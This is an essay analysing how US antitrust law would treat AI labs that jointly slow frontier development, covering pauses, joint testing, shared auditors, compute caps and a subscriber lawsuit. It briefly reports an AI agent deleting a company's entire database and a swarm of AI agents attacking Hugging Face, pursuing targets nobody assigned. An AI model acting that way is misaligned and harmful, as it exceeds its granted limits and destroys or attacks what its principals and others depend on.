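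AI developers defending an agreement to slow development must first persuade the court to apply the rule of reason, because under the per se rule it won't consider their justifications. *AI Pacing Agreements*, a guide by the law firm Holland & Knight, warns that no safety justification is likely to make an agreement lawful if a court classifies it as a naked restraint, meaning one whose only purpose is to restrict competition. It cites *FTC v. Superior Court Trial Lawyers Association* (1990), in which lawyers who defended poor people in Washington, DC, had refused new cases until the city raised their fees. The Supreme Court was willing to assume that higher fees had led to better representation, but it still condemned the boycott under the per se rule.

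Under the rule of reason, as the Supreme Court described it in *Ohio v. American Express* (2018), the plaintiff must first show that the agreement harms competition. The defendants can then offer a procompetitive justification. If they prove one, the plaintiff can still win by showing that the defendants could have achieved the same benefit with less harm to competition.

### Moving researchers to safety work

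Suppose labs A and B each employ 1,000 researchers, of whom 900 work on making models more capable and 100 on making them safer. They agree to each move 300 people from capability work to safety work for six months. Their next models will be late, but the labs are doing as much research as before, and a reliable way to stop a model from helping hackers is as much an innovation as a way to raise its score on a mathematics test. The labs' lawyers would say that the plaintiffs have counted only the capability research.

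This argument is meant to satisfy the presumption, and it has decent support. Acemoglu's work on distorted innovation suggests that companies neglect research whose benefits go to other people, and safety research fits that description well. Enforcers also treated protective technology as valuable innovation when they pursued carmakers over smog controls and diesel exhaust.

To prove that safety work increased, the labs would need records of each project's staff, spending and computing power before and after the agreement. Computing power may be the most useful of these, because a lab can easily relabel a capability team as a safety team but would find it harder to disguise what its chips were used for. The labs would also have to show that the extra safety work produced results, such as finding and fixing faults, and that it would not have happened without the agreement. Comparing them with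 labs outside the agreement would help to show what would have happened without it.

Even perfect records showing that total innovation did not fall might not satisfy a judge if the labs' customers care mainly about capability. Suppose waiting costs those customers $500m, and the extra safety work is worth $50m to them and $2bn to hospitals that don't use the models. Society gains $1.55bn, but the customers lose $450m, and a judge applying the consumer welfare standard would normally focus on the effect on customers.

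If the customers are instead banks that worry about leaked data and value the same work at $600m, they would be $100m better off. The labs could prove this with contracts in which customers paid more for a better-tested model, or with purchasing rules that require particular safeguards. But the plaintiffs could fairly reply that if banks will pay that much for safety, A could have moved its researchers on its own and won the banks' business.

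Roger Alford, a law professor at Notre Dame, was formerly second in command at the Antitrust Division. According to the French technology site Clubic, he warned that the labs could face a charge of colluding on quality, which means agreeing not to improve their products, if they collectively agreed not to deploy safety measures. The German carmakers did something similar when they agreed not to clean exhaust better than the law required.

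His warning can apply even to labs that want more safety, because an agreement on how much safety work to do can easily become an agreement to do no more than that. If A and B agree on six months of testing, neither has to fear that the other will do nine and advertise it. Capability is also a kind of quality, probably the kind most customers would name first, so a joint limit on capability is more directly open to the same charge. The labs could avoid the first problem by agreeing on a minimum amount of safety research that each is free to exceed, but they could avoid the second only by dropping the limit on capability.

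### A disaster would shrink the market too

The passenger airship business never recovered after the *Hindenburg* burned in 1937, though aeroplanes would probably have replaced airships soon anyway. A terrible accident with AI could likewise lead governments to shut down much of the AI industry. Customers would then lose far more than they would by waiting a few months for a new model.

Suppose AI services are worth $100bn a year to their customers. An agreed delay would cost those customers $5bn, and an accident that closed the market for five years would cost them $500bn. If the delay cuts the chance of such an accident from 2 percent to 0.5 percent, it saves customers an expected $7.5bn, a net gain of $2.5bn. This calculation leaves out everyone who is not a customer. It is also consistent with the presumption, since it still treats more output as good and only measures output over a longer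 period.

David Lawrence, a former policy director of the Justice Department's Antitrust Division, made an argument of this kind in 2026. According to Clubic, he wrote on LinkedIn after leaving the Department that agreements to prevent a catastrophic risk increase output and promote competition, and that the ancillary restraints doctrine protects them. He is hard to dismiss as soft on technology companies. In March, while he was still policy director, MLex (2026) reported his remark that there was a "pretty wide consensus" that American enforcers had waited too long to act against the previous generation of internet companies.

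An ancillary restraint is a limit on competition that is reasonably necessary to a wider legitimate collaboration, so judges assess it under the rule of reason. A baker's promise not to open another shop nearby is an early example. Mondaq's recent legal update *Collaborations In The Chemicals Industry* describes how the same doctrine separates lawful from unlawful purchasing deals. The European Commission fined several buyers of the chemical ethylene a total of €260m for coordinating how they negotiated its price, because they had no joint project to justify it. But chemical companies developing a product together may need to agree on what they will pay for its ingredients, and American courts should not automatically condemn them for it.

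Lawrence's argument therefore contains two claims that require different evidence. The labs would need a forecast to show that the delay increases output, and a real collaboration that would not work without the delay to show that the delay is ancillary.

The weak part of this argument is its forecast of how much a delay would reduce risk. If the delay cut the risk of an accident only from 2 percent to 1.5 percent, it would save customers an expected $2.5bn but still leave them $2.5bn worse off overall. Nobody can currently measure the risk of an AI disaster precisely enough to distinguish this case from one in which customers benefit. The FTC's commissioners wanted better evidence than executives' expectations before they would believe that Illumina could speed up a cancer test, and forecasting the risk of an AI disaster is much harder.

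Judges have also heard similar arguments that a restraint protects the market itself. In *United States v. Socony-Vacuum Oil* (1940), oil companies had jointly bought up surplus petrol to stop prices from collapsing, and they argued that they were saving their industry from ruinous competition. The Supreme Court replied that price-fixers had always made such claims. The engineers in *Professional Engineers* could likewise have argued that collapsing buildings harm the building trade. If AI killed everyone, the AI market would end too, but it is strange to have to give a judge that as the reason for preventing it.

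The other half of Lawrence's argument is much more useful to the labs. Suppose A and B set up a joint testing centre, and each hands over its unreleased model so that the other's staff can attack it. Neither would do this if the other could learn its methods and release first. They therefore agree not to release the submitted models until the tests are finished, which takes six weeks. The wait makes the tests possible, much as the baker's promise made the sale possible. A judge could check this from the contract without having to predict a catastrophe.

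If the labs agree only to pause, the pause does not serve any wider collaboration. Calling it ancillary to "preventing a catastrophe" would not help much, because the ancillary restraints doctrine requires a collaboration, and almost any cartel can name a worthy purpose. The doctrine also limits how long the pause can last. Six weeks of testing would justify a six-week pause, but not another four months with no testing.

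### The customers are in danger too

Subscribers to AI services are among the people an AI disaster could kill, for example through an engineered virus. Suppose labs agree to delay a new model, which costs a typical subscriber $30 but lowers each person's chance of dying in an AI disaster by 1 in 100,000. If a life is worth $5m, the lower risk is worth $50 to each person, so the typical subscriber is $20 better off. The labs can show this gain without counting any benefit to people outside the market.

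The labs rebut the presumption on the facts. They accept that consumer welfare is what matters, but say that releasing this particular innovation this early would reduce it. Their claim is more modest than the engineers' criticism of competition itself, because it concerns only a product. No statute declares that every new product is good for its buyers, and a judge could accept that some are not without deciding that competition is bad.

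The engineers' clients were also in danger, since many of them would have used the buildings, but the Supreme Court still rejected the safety argument. It later rejected a similar one from the dentists. A judge who followed those opinions would tell the labs that subscribers can decide for themselves whether a new model is worth the risk.

The labs' best answer is that a subscriber can't protect herself from other people's use of AI by choosing her own service carefully. She can avoid a model that might delete her files, like the AI agent that, according to Tom's Hardware, deleted a company's entire database. But her choice won't protect her if somebody else uses a model to make a virus. This makes her different from the buyers of badly made goods whom Stevens had in mind.

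The same answer creates a problem elsewhere in the case, because it shows that she benefits as a member of the public. Her neighbour, who has never used AI, also gets the $50 and gives up nothing for it. Felstead says the risks of frontier AI fall largely on people who are not parties to any transaction, and he thinks this might lead a court to treat some pauses more leniently. That is possible, but under current doctrine the point mostly helps the plaintiffs argue that the benefit lies outside the market.

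Some customers can also lose even when the average customer gains. A programmer who would have gained $500 from having the new model six months earlier gets the same $50 safety benefit and is $450 worse off. He could sue, and he might be the sort of customer who would. The four subscribers who sued the developers seem closer to the typical subscriber, since they accept that AI should slow down for safety, but they don't concede that the agreement benefits them. In their complaint, they call the agreement a "shortcut" that replaces individual accountability with collective restraint.

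### Wanting to slow down, but only together

Each lab may prefer a slower pace and still be unable to slow down alone. The leading labs acknowledged "intense competitive pressure not to unilaterally slow" development in a statement they signed in July 2026, which the subscribers now cite against them. Felstead recalls that tens of thousands of people signed an open letter in 2023 calling on every lab to pause its training for six months, and no lab paused. Anthropic has since said that it would expect to slow down or pause if other leading developers verifiably did the same.

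Felstead (2025), in *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks*, relies on a 2019 paper by Amanda Askell and others, who called the neglect of safety in a race a collective action problem. Everyone would be better off cooperating, but each participant thinks it is in its own interest not to. With invented profits for the next six months, the problem looks like this:

| | B waits | B releases |
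|---|---|---|
| A waits | A earns $5bn, B earns $5bn | A earns $2bn, B earns $7bn |
| A releases | A earns $7bn, B earns $2bn | A earns $4bn, B earns $4bn |

A earns more by releasing whether or not B waits, and the same is true for B. Both therefore release and earn $4bn each, although each would have earned $5bn if both had waited. On this view, both labs already want to wait but need an agreement to do so.

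The same table would describe two petrol stations instead of two labs, with thousands in place of billions, if "wait" meant keeping the price high and "release" meant cutting it. The owners would wish just as sincerely that they could both stop cutting prices. A judge who saw only the table could not distinguish a safety agreement from a price-fixing agreement. In both cases, competition prevents firms from doing what they would like to do together, and that is largely its purpose.

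The labs therefore have to show that customers want the delay too and can't buy it from a single company. Suppose nine in ten subscribers would give up six months of the new model if everybody else did. None of them would pay for a slower service while others kept using the fast one, because that would cost them money without making them safer. Sales would then suggest that customers want speed, but most would choose the delay if they were surveyed about one that applied to everyone.

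Courts have sometimes accepted that rivals must cooperate to offer some products. In *Broadcast Music v. CBS* (1979), thousands of composers sold broadcasters a single licence covering all their music. This set a common price, but no composer could have offered such a licence alone, so the Supreme Court refused to apply the per se rule. In the 1984 college football case, it again used the rule of reason because teams need shared rules to play one another. But it struck down the limits on televised games because they raised prices and left fewer games to watch.

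Those cases help least with a simple pause, which takes a product off the market and puts nothing new in its place. The usual argument for letting labs slow down together is that competition is the danger and escaping it is the benefit. A judge would have to drop the presumption to accept that argument, and *Professional Engineers* applies most strongly against it. The argument is stronger if the cooperation creates something customers can use, such as common safety test results. No single lab could offer those, so the labs would be satisfying the presumption with a better product.

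Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, doubts that the labs need to agree on anything. According to Clubic, he thinks they already have a strong incentive to correct their models' behaviour, because consumers will never buy a dangerous product. This argument is much less convincing when a model satisfies its buyers but harms other people.

### Describing the same delay differently

John Bergmayer, legal director of the advocacy group Public Knowledge, thinks the labs have made their position harder to defend by the way they describe their plans. According to Clubic, he says antitrust economists look first at whether an agreement reduces output and care less about the stated reason. The labs could have emphasised that they were developing safety protocols together, with slower releases as a consequence.

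Holland & Knight make the same point by contrasting two sentences that a judge might read in a contract. The first begins "we will collectively slow capability development". In the second, the companies promise to invest jointly in safety research "while independently determining our development timelines". The labs could reach the same release dates under either, but the second would leave each lab free to go ahead, and some would do so.

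Careful wording will not protect an agreement if the labs' emails show that they wanted the delay and added the research later. A plaintiff's lawyer could easily cite Amodei's essay, "We Must Pace the Frontier", as evidence of that motive. Bergmayer's advice is more useful to labs that have not yet agreed on anything, because they can design the safety work first and then work out how much delay it needs.

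The labs' best prospect is therefore to satisfy the presumption. A judge who accepts that joint testing improves the product does not have to rule that competition is dangerous or estimate the probability of a disaster. The labs could in principle rebut the presumption, and the facts might one day be strong enough, for instance if a model had already seriously harmed its own users and its successor had the same fault. A trial judge cannot realistically drop the presumption altogether, because only the Supreme Court or Congress can do that.

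Labs that satisfy the presumption must still get through the last step of the rule of reason, where plaintiffs can propose many less restrictive alternatives to a pause. Felstead (2026), in *How Antitrust Can Promote AI Safety Collaborations*, lists several ways for labs to cooperate without a pause, including testing one another's models, exchanging reports of accidents and near misses, and sharing computing power for safety work. OpenAI and Anthropic tested each other's publicly released models in 2025. Each lab could also admit outside evaluators, or give its model to hospital suppliers before other customers, without consulting a competitor. The lawyer Evan Miller, in *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate*, argues that companies already have more room for collective safety work than the debate about an antitrust waiver suggests.

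The labs would answer that none of these measures gives them time to fix faults. If tests show that a model can break into hospital software, and the lab expects its competitor to release next week, better tests only mean that the lab will release its model knowing about the fault. That is a fair answer for a specific fault with a known repair time. In *Alston* the Supreme Court also said that businesses don't have to use the least restrictive means, so a judge should give the labs some latitude over whether to wait six weeks or eight. The labs would have more trouble defending a general slowdown, because they could not say which fault each month of delay was for.

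Past cooperation in emergencies is a limited precedent for slowing AI development. ProMarket notes that during the Covid pandemic, the Department of Justice told medical suppliers it would not challenge their joint efforts to produce and distribute protective equipment and medicines faster. Those companies were increasing output, so the Department could approve their plans without questioning the presumption.

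### Safety as a cover for a cartel

Critics of the labs suspect that leading companies are using safety as a pretext to stop others from catching up. *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier* (Hanley and Rao, 2026) calls the request for an antitrust exemption "a ruse". *Creating an AI cartel under the guise of geopolitics* (2026), an article in the Italian newspaper Il Foglio, makes the accusation in more detail. It focuses on Amodei's proposal that independent evaluators should work inside AI companies. Anthropic has promised to adopt the proposal on its own and wants governments to require its competitors to do the same.

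Economists call this kind of strategy raising rivals' costs. If the evaluators cost each company $50m a year, a lab with $10bn in revenue would spend 0.5% of it on them, while a start-up with $100m would spend half. The economist Bruce Yandle observed that preachers and bootleggers both supported laws against selling alcohol on Sundays, the preachers for moral reasons and the bootleggers because the laws closed their competitors. Il Foglio says Anthropic plays both roles.

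The point about costs is good, but it doesn't show that the evaluators are useless. The bootleggers' profits were not evidence about whether the preachers were right about drink. The cost could also be scaled to a company's size or to how capable its models are, which would remove much of the advantage.

A freeze on capability is harder to make fair. In WKAR's *How an 'AI freeze' could make big AI companies bigger and hurt* (2026), former FTC commissioner Alvaro Bedoya warns that smaller companies could not compete on quality and would have to sell to a larger one or close. Nick Frosst, a co-founder of the AI company Cohere, says a privately coordinated slowdown would lock in the advantage of the few labs with the most computing power, money and distribution.

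David Bellamy, a research scientist at the Institute of Foundation Models in the United Arab Emirates, estimates that the institute's model is about six months behind those of OpenAI and Anthropic. If the leading labs paused for six months and the institute did not, it might catch up by the end, and the pause would have delayed the danger very little. An agreement among the leaders alone may therefore fail to protect anyone for long. Requiring followers such as the institute to pause as well would preserve the leaders' lead, which makes the agreement look more like a cartel.

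A judge could look for signs of which kind of agreement the labs had made. Raising the price of their existing models during the pause would count against the labs, and they could promise in advance not to do so. An end date set by outside experts, or tied to a particular patch, would be more reassuring than one the labs chose. It would also be reassuring if the limit applied only to the most capable models and left smaller companies free to catch up to a level that testers already considered safe.

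Good intentions would not settle the matter. In *Should the First Amendment Protect Prosocial Cartels?*, Singh (2026) opposes free speech immunity for groups such as advertisers who jointly boycott a platform for both commercial and social reasons, and wants courts to assess them under the rule of reason. AI labs should welcome that approach, since a court would at least consider their arguments, but they would still have to prove a benefit that the judge could count.

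### What antitrust experts told the Chamber of Commerce

In November 2026 the United States Chamber of Commerce, a business lobby, published *AI & Antitrust* (2026), a survey of antitrust experts. The survey asked how the law should treat competing AI companies that agree safety requires slowing or coordinating new capabilities. The experts could answer that existing principles are enough, or that companies need an exemption or official guidance. The Chamber published the answers anonymously and did not say how many experts replied, so the survey is more useful as a collection of arguments than as a measure of opinion.

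Most of them opposed an exemption, and the most common answer was that agency guidance would be useful. One thought the rule of reason could already handle legitimate cooperation, but warned of a long history of companies setting "anticompetitive standards under color of safety justifications". Another said the major developers had already shown they lacked the right incentives, and that the government should regulate AI before harm occurs. At least one would consider an exemption for explicit coordination because they feared a slippery slope without one.

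The sharpest answer came from an expert who objected to relying on existing principles if that meant letting agencies and courts "offset competitive harm with non-competition benefits". The expert thought that *Professional Engineers* arguably forbids such balancing and that the agencies lack both the authority and the expertise to do it. The expert also warned that if the agencies accepted safety as a reason to restrict competition, other people would ask them to accept whatever social or economic goal was popular at the time.

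That objection defeats any argument that depends on the $2bn saved by hospitals outside the market. It barely weakens the claim that joint testing gives customers a better model, because product quality is a competition benefit. Its effect is least clear for the subscriber who is $20 better off because she is less likely to die. She is a consumer who benefits, but she would benefit just as much if she cancelled her subscription.

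The same respondent still wanted guidance, partly because the agencies can withdraw it more easily than Congress can repeal a statute. But if the agencies are not allowed to weigh safety against competition, their guidance could cover only agreements that a company could already defend as good for competition. The guidance also would not bind private plaintiffs, so the four subscribers could still have sued.

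## How the form of a slowdown changes its legal treatment

Antitrust law treats a company that delays its own model very differently from a group of companies that sign a contract to delay together, even if customers wait the same six months either way. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, published on 12 September, Amodei (2026) proposed both unilateral and joint steps, for two reasons. AI systems had begun to speed up the building of their own successors, and the attack on Hugging Face had shown that a swarm of AI agents could work together against targets nobody had given them. He worried that within six to twelve months a more capable swarm could take over the internet and do hundreds of billions of dollars of damage.

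He wanted developers to improve their models more slowly, but did not ask anyone to stop training them. He thought an extra year or two before models reached critical capabilities could greatly reduce the danger if researchers used the time well. First, each company would let outside evaluators work inside it, which Anthropic promised to do whether or not anyone followed. Companies in democratic countries would then agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of progress. Finally, democratic governments would try to coordinate with authoritarian ones.

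Amodei acknowledged a legal problem with the second step, writing that some forms of coordination were "legally challenging" and would need government support. Holland & Knight quote a footnote in which he mentions "waivers of antitrust restrictions". CBS News reports his suggestion that the government could mediate the talks, or at least "issue a narrow waiver for certain kinds of safety conversations". *Dario Amodei’s AI Cartel*, in The American Conservative, quotes a passage in which he calls regulation the most effective way to slow progress because it would cover companies that refused to cooperate.

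The four biggest labs endorsed a slower pace within nine hours, according to Berkowitz's *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* (2026). Sam Altman of OpenAI agreed "that we need to pace the frontier" and promised to admit evaluators too. Elon Musk of SpaceXAI wrote "Dario is right". Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind said the essay pointed towards the "right path forward" and linked it to his own plan for an industry body that would test models before release, according to Sharma's *From AI race to AI brakes* (2026).

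According to The Indian Express' *Should frontier AI development slow down?*, Altman added the next day that OpenAI did not need to wait for an antitrust exemption before starting work. He and Amodei seem to disagree, but they could both be right, because a company needs no exemption to let an evaluator into its own offices but might well need one to agree with its rivals on how fast to improve its models.

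### A lab that slows down alone

Anthropic has delayed the first stage of training for its next model by at least six weeks to improve security and alignment, according to a post by Amodei quoted in Hot Air's *Anthropic's Dario Amodei* (2026), a hostile commentary on his plans. OpenAI paused training on its GPT-6 Astra model for just over two weeks earlier in the year. If each company made its decision alone, Section 1 of the Sherman Act does not apply.

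Customers waiting for a useful model still lose something when it is delayed by six weeks, whoever decided on the delay. That loss fits the presumption that faster innovation benefits consumers, but antitrust law gives customers no claim over it. A company has no general duty to innovate as fast as it can, and a customer who dislikes the delay can buy from a competitor that hasn't slowed down.

A second lab may also notice the delay and decide to take more time. In *Bell Atlantic v. Twombly* (2007), customers complained that the regional telephone companies had stayed out of one another's territories. The Supreme Court held that such parallel behaviour was not enough for a lawsuit to proceed, since each company could have had its own reasons for not expanding. The plaintiffs needed to allege facts that plausibly suggested an agreement.

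The wording of a lab's announcement matters more than the lab might expect. A lab that says it will delay its model by six weeks has announced a decision, but one that says it will delay if its competitors do has made something closer to an offer. In 2006 the FTC settled charges against Valassis, a publisher of coupon inserts for newspapers, whose chief executive had used a call with investors to explain how his company and its only rival could end a price war. The FTC did not need to show that the rival had accepted, because it can act against an invitation to collude under the FTC Act. Anthropic was honest about the problem when it said it would expect to pause if other developers verifiably did the same, but a careful lawyer would probably have preferred a vaguer statement.

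### Evaluators inside each lab

Under Amodei's first step, a company signs a contract with an outside evaluator without making any commitment to its competitors. Holland & Knight say the arrangement does not require competitors to coordinate. The evaluators would get desks, badges, laptops and "permissions mostly comparable to what internal risk assessment teams have", according to International Business Times' *Rivals Sam Altman and Elon Musk Rally Behind Dario Amodei's Call*. They would check whether the company kept its safety promises, report incidents and help judge its training methods as well as its finished models. Amodei compares them to the supervisors that regulators sometimes place inside banks.

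Admitting inspectors reduces innovation only slightly. Some engineers will spend time answering questions, and a company may delay a model after reading a bad report, but it makes that decision itself. Even if a judge treated Altman's promise to admit inspectors as an agreement with Anthropic, each company could still develop models as fast as it liked, so the judge would have very little to object to under the presumption.

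Evaluators could help labs coordinate by passing information between them. Suppose the same firm works inside labs A and B and knows when each plans to release its next model. If its staff let A know that B is running late, A has less reason to hurry. The labs can deal with this by using separate teams and keeping release dates out of any shared report.

Anthropic does not restrain its competitors by spending its own money on evaluation, although cost is a more familiar complaint. The American Conservative says Anthropic has hired the consultancy Accenture as an evaluator for $1bn over five years, which a smaller developer could not match. But competitors would have to pay for evaluators only if a government made them compulsory.

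### Joint safety research

Labs that do safety research together are making an agreement, but Congress has given agreements of this kind some protection. It passed the National Cooperative Research Act in 1984, when many politicians worried that antitrust law was stopping American companies from pooling their research as Japanese companies did. In 1993, it extended the act to joint production and renamed it the National Cooperative Research and Production Act.

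Under the act, a court must judge a qualifying joint venture under the rule of reason, so a plaintiff cannot win simply by showing that competitors worked together. If the members notify the Department of Justice and the FTC within 90 days of signing their agreement, a successful plaintiff can recover only actual losses instead of the usual triple damages. For a $50m loss, the members would owe $50m plus interest and costs, rather than $150m. The government publishes a notice of the venture, so the venture can't stay secret.

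This protection is useful to two labs that want to build a better tool for detecting deception in AI models, but much less useful if they also want to slow down. The act excludes agreements that restrict a member's other research, except where the restriction is reasonably necessary to prevent misuse of confidential information from the venture. It also excludes most agreements about how members market or distribute their own products, an exclusion that would cover a shared release date. Holland & Knight therefore describe the protection as only partial.

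These exclusions fit the act's purpose. Congress wanted companies to cooperate because it expected them to invent more as a result, so the act rests on the presumption that faster innovation benefits consumers. A lab that used the act to defend a slowdown would be seeking protection meant for companies that speed up innovation. The two labs that agreed to hold back their models for six weeks during joint tests would have to defend the delay itself under the ancillary restraints doctrine.

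Sharing an unreleased model carries more antitrust risk than sharing finished safety research. Lawfare notes that collaboration involving models before release may face greater antitrust uncertainty. Musk has proposed that competitors review one another's models before release to find security flaws. A reviewer from a rival company would learn what the developer planned to release and roughly when, and would have a commercial reason to find problems. Independent testers could look for the same flaws without that incentive.

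Labs can also exclude others from access to a model. AI Central's *The "Safety" Cartel* describes Project Glasswing, which gives members of a consortium exclusive access to an Anthropic model, Mythos Preview, to find weaknesses in critical infrastructure. This resembles giving the hospitals' suppliers lab A's model before anybody else. But an analysis cited by AI Central argued that the arrangement might violate Section 1, and pointed to AI companies' record of overstating security risks to justify restricting access. The objection would be stronger if the members had refused to admit a company that needed the model to protect its customers.

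### One auditor, several contracts

Labs could each sign a contract with the same auditor instead of with one another. The auditor would test their models and tell a lab to pause if its model failed. If each lab pauses only when its own model fails, this is similar to hiring an embedded evaluator. Felstead considers separate contracts easier to defend than a formal agreement among the labs, but warns that one lab's failure may suppress another lab's output.

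Suppose four labs each have a 10 percent chance of failing the auditor's test in any three-month period, and the chances are independent. If a failure stops only the lab that failed, each lab pauses 10 percent of the time. If any failure stops all four, each lab pauses about 34 percent of the time (1 − 0.9⁴). In about 24 percent of periods, each lab would have to stop because another lab's model failed, even though its own passed.

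A plaintiff would focus on that 24 percent. Customers of the lab that passed would be waiting for a model in which the auditor had found nothing wrong. The labs could reply that similar models tend to have similar faults, so a failure at B suggests that A's model may have the same problem. That may be true, and it could justify testing A's model again, but it does not obviously justify stopping A's work until B fixes its model.

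Separate contracts would not necessarily hide the agreement either. In *Toys "R" Us v. FTC* (2000), a retailer had persuaded several toy makers to limit what they sold to discount warehouse clubs. Each toy maker dealt with the retailer, but would go along only if its competitors did too. A federal appeals court upheld the FTC's finding that the toy makers had in effect agreed with one another. If A's lawyers asked the auditor whether B had signed before they signed themselves, a judge could reason the same way.

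### A pause triggered by a failed test

In *Coordinated Pausing* (2023), Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett describe how developers could pause together when one of them finds a dangerous capability. The developers test their models, and if a model fails, its developer stops work on it. The other developers hear about the failure and pause work on similar models while researchers investigate and reduce the danger. Everyone resumes once the models meet agreed safety thresholds.

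Alaga and Schuett describe several versions of a pause, including one with a shared auditor. In the weakest version, each developer decides for itself whether to pause, under public pressure. This raises little antitrust concern, but Felstead doubts that it would achieve much. In a stronger version, the developers commit to pausing together, which Felstead thinks raises the legal risk significantly because a court might apply the per se rule.

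The scheme has an advantage over a general slowdown. Work stops because of a particular capability in a particular model, and restarts when somebody has dealt with it. Customers still lose access to newer models, which the presumption would count as harm. But under the rule of reason, the labs could show the judge a specific fault and the date they fixed it.

The developers have to make the pause hold. Anthropic has said that a credible pause must specify what triggers it, what lifts it and who adjudicates. But a plaintiff would need to find these same terms to prove an agreement. Felstead points out that commitments, duties to notify, verification and consequences for not complying all help to show that competitors made an agreement, and what they agreed.

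The earlier figures for labs A and B show why a vague understanding would not be enough. Each earned $5bn if both waited and $7bn if it alone released its model, so breaking the pause was worth $2bn. If inspectors were certain to catch a cheat, a penalty of just over $2bn would deter cheating. If they caught only half the cheats, the penalty would have to exceed $4bn. The labs would therefore need inspectors in each other's buildings and a contract requiring a company to pay billions of dollars if it released a new product.

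As the economist George Stigler explained in 1964, price-fixers must also agree on terms, detect cheating and punish it. They usually try to do this in secret, and plaintiffs spend years piecing the arrangement together from hotel bills and telephone records. AI labs with a credible pause would have put the terms, monitoring and penalties in writing. A looser agreement would be harder to prove but less likely to work.

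Making a slowdown agreement public helps the participants somewhat. Secrecy suggests that they know they are doing something wrong, and a judge applying the rule of reason may look more favorably on an agreement whose terms anyone can read. But openness does not help with the court's earlier decision about whether to hear the justification at all.

### A cap on training compute

Holland & Knight says Amodei suggested that developers might also limit what goes into a new model, including the computing power used in training, the design of training runs, and the use of AI to improve AI. A cap on computing power is the easiest to check, because chips are expensive and hard to hide. It is probably also the form of slowdown on this list most vulnerable to an antitrust challenge, since it applies whether or not a model has failed a test.

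Suppose labs A, B and C plan to train their next models with 5, 3 and 1 units of computing power, then agree that none will use more than 2. Total use falls from 9 units to 5, and C is unaffected. If better software lets the labs do twice as much with the same chips each year, B could build its planned model after about seven months, and A after about sixteen. The labs would still compete to write efficient software, but they would have agreed to stop competing on computing power, one of the main ways they improve their models.

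A judge might describe an agreement among labs to use fewer chips as an agreement on an input, but see it as in effect an agreement on output. In a 1965 precedent, a federal appeals court upheld an FTC order against American macaroni makers who had agreed, during a shortage of durum wheat, to use a mixture containing only half durum. The court did so because the agreement reduced demand for durum and so held down its price. Labs that agreed to use fewer chips could expect a similar complaint from chip sellers, as well as one from their own subscribers.

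The cap's defenders would say that it gives more time for every kind of safety work. That breadth is also its legal weakness. Without a particular fault to cite, the labs would have to argue that a slower pace is better in general, and *Professional Engineers* is precedent against that argument.

### The subscribers' case

Four people who pay for ChatGPT, Claude, Grok or Gemini sued Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google over Amodei's essay on 18 September 2026 in the federal court for the Northern District of California. Their lawsuit does not allege anything as definite as a compute cap. The plaintiffs are in Florida and California, according to Law360's *AI Cos. Hit With Antitrust Suit Over Deal To 'Pace The Frontier'*, and they want to represent paying subscribers across the country.

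They say the companies illegally agreed to slow development, mostly through the public statements of 12 September. According to Hindustan Times' *'Violates antitrust laws'*, they trace the coordination to July, when senior employees of several labs signed the statement about competitive pressure. The alleged harm is that a subscription is worth less if the service improves more slowly than it would under competition.

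The subscribers must first show an agreement. Altman said "I agree with Dario," but people can agree with an opinion without promising to act on it. The only specific promise Altman made that day was to admit evaluators. Amodei had also written that some of the coordination he wanted would need government support, which suggests that the companies had not already made a deal.

*Interstate Circuit v. United States* (1939) helps the subscribers. A Texas cinema operator sent eight film distributors the same letter, which named all eight as recipients and asked each to impose certain terms on rival cinemas. Nobody proved that the distributors had discussed the letter with one another, but they went along with its main demands. The Supreme Court inferred an agreement because each knew that "concerted action was contemplated and invited". The subscribers could argue that Amodei's essay was a similar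 invitation and that the replies accepted it. They would still need evidence that the companies then acted on the invitation.

Anthropic's six-week delay could be hard to classify. Anthropic would describe it as the kind of unilateral decision that the subscribers say they don't object to, but the subscribers could call it the first step in carrying out the bargain. Internal messages would probably settle the matter. An email about unfinished security work would support Anthropic, while one about whether OpenAI was keeping its side of the bargain would be very damaging.

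The harm is small for each subscriber but potentially large for the group. Suppose 20 million people pay $20 a month, and slower progress makes the service worth 5 percent less than it would have been. Each loses $1 a month, or $6 over six months. Nobody would sue over $6, but the group would have lost $120m, which antitrust law would triple to $360m. This is why the plaintiffs want to sue as a class.

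Those figures depend on many assumptions. Under the per se rule, the plaintiffs wouldn't have to prove that the agreement harmed competition generally, but to win damages they would still have to show that it harmed them. They would need to estimate how good ChatGPT would have become without the agreement and show that OpenAI would not have charged more for the better version. An order stopping the agreement would be easier to justify, because they would need to show only a threatened loss.

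The presumption helps the plaintiffs most here, because they can describe slower improvement as a worse product without first showing that each missing improvement would have benefited anyone. The companies could try to prove that the missing improvements would not have been beneficial, but as defendants they may be reluctant to tell a jury that their next products are too dangerous to sell.

### What officials have offered so far

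PYMNTS's *Lawmakers Question AI Industry Push for Antitrust Waiver* reports that lawmakers, regulators and some smaller technology companies have asked whether the proposed waiver would strengthen the largest developers. Ferguson, the FTC's chairman, has spoken of "moat-digging", meaning established companies making their market harder to enter. Stanley Woodward of the Department of Justice has offered meetings, which may help a lab explain its plans but would not protect it if it went ahead with them.

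Ferguson does want companies to have clearer rules. The agencies withdrew their guidelines on collaboration among competitors in December 2024, and he said the previous administration did so "entirely out of spite and resentment", according to AI Central. The comment period for the inquiry into a replacement closed in May 2026, and the agencies had published nothing new by July. In the Chamber of Commerce's November survey, antitrust experts were still asking for guidance.

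The old guidelines, since withdrawn, would have given the labs only limited protection. In them, the antitrust agencies promised not to challenge most research collaborations if at least three other independent efforts had the means and the incentive to do similar work. If only the four companies in the lawsuit counted as serious competitors, a venture between any two would leave just two others. The promise also did not cover agreements that fell under the per se rule. The International Center for Law & Economics, a research group, has proposed that the new guidelines protect research collaborations with a market share of up to 25 percent, a limit that most combinations of leading labs would exceed.

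### Letters, guidance and statutes

When people ask for antitrust "clarity", they may mean any of several things, and these protect a company to very different degrees.

| Measure | Effect on federal enforcers | Effect on private lawsuits |
|---|---|---|
| Business review letter | The Department of Justice says whether it currently intends to sue | None |
| New guidelines | Both agencies explain which agreements they would challenge | None directly, though a judge may find the reasoning persuasive |
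| Notice under the research act | They must argue under the rule of reason | The same, with actual instead of triple damages |
| Statutory exemption | They cannot sue over the conduct it covers | Suits over that conduct fail |

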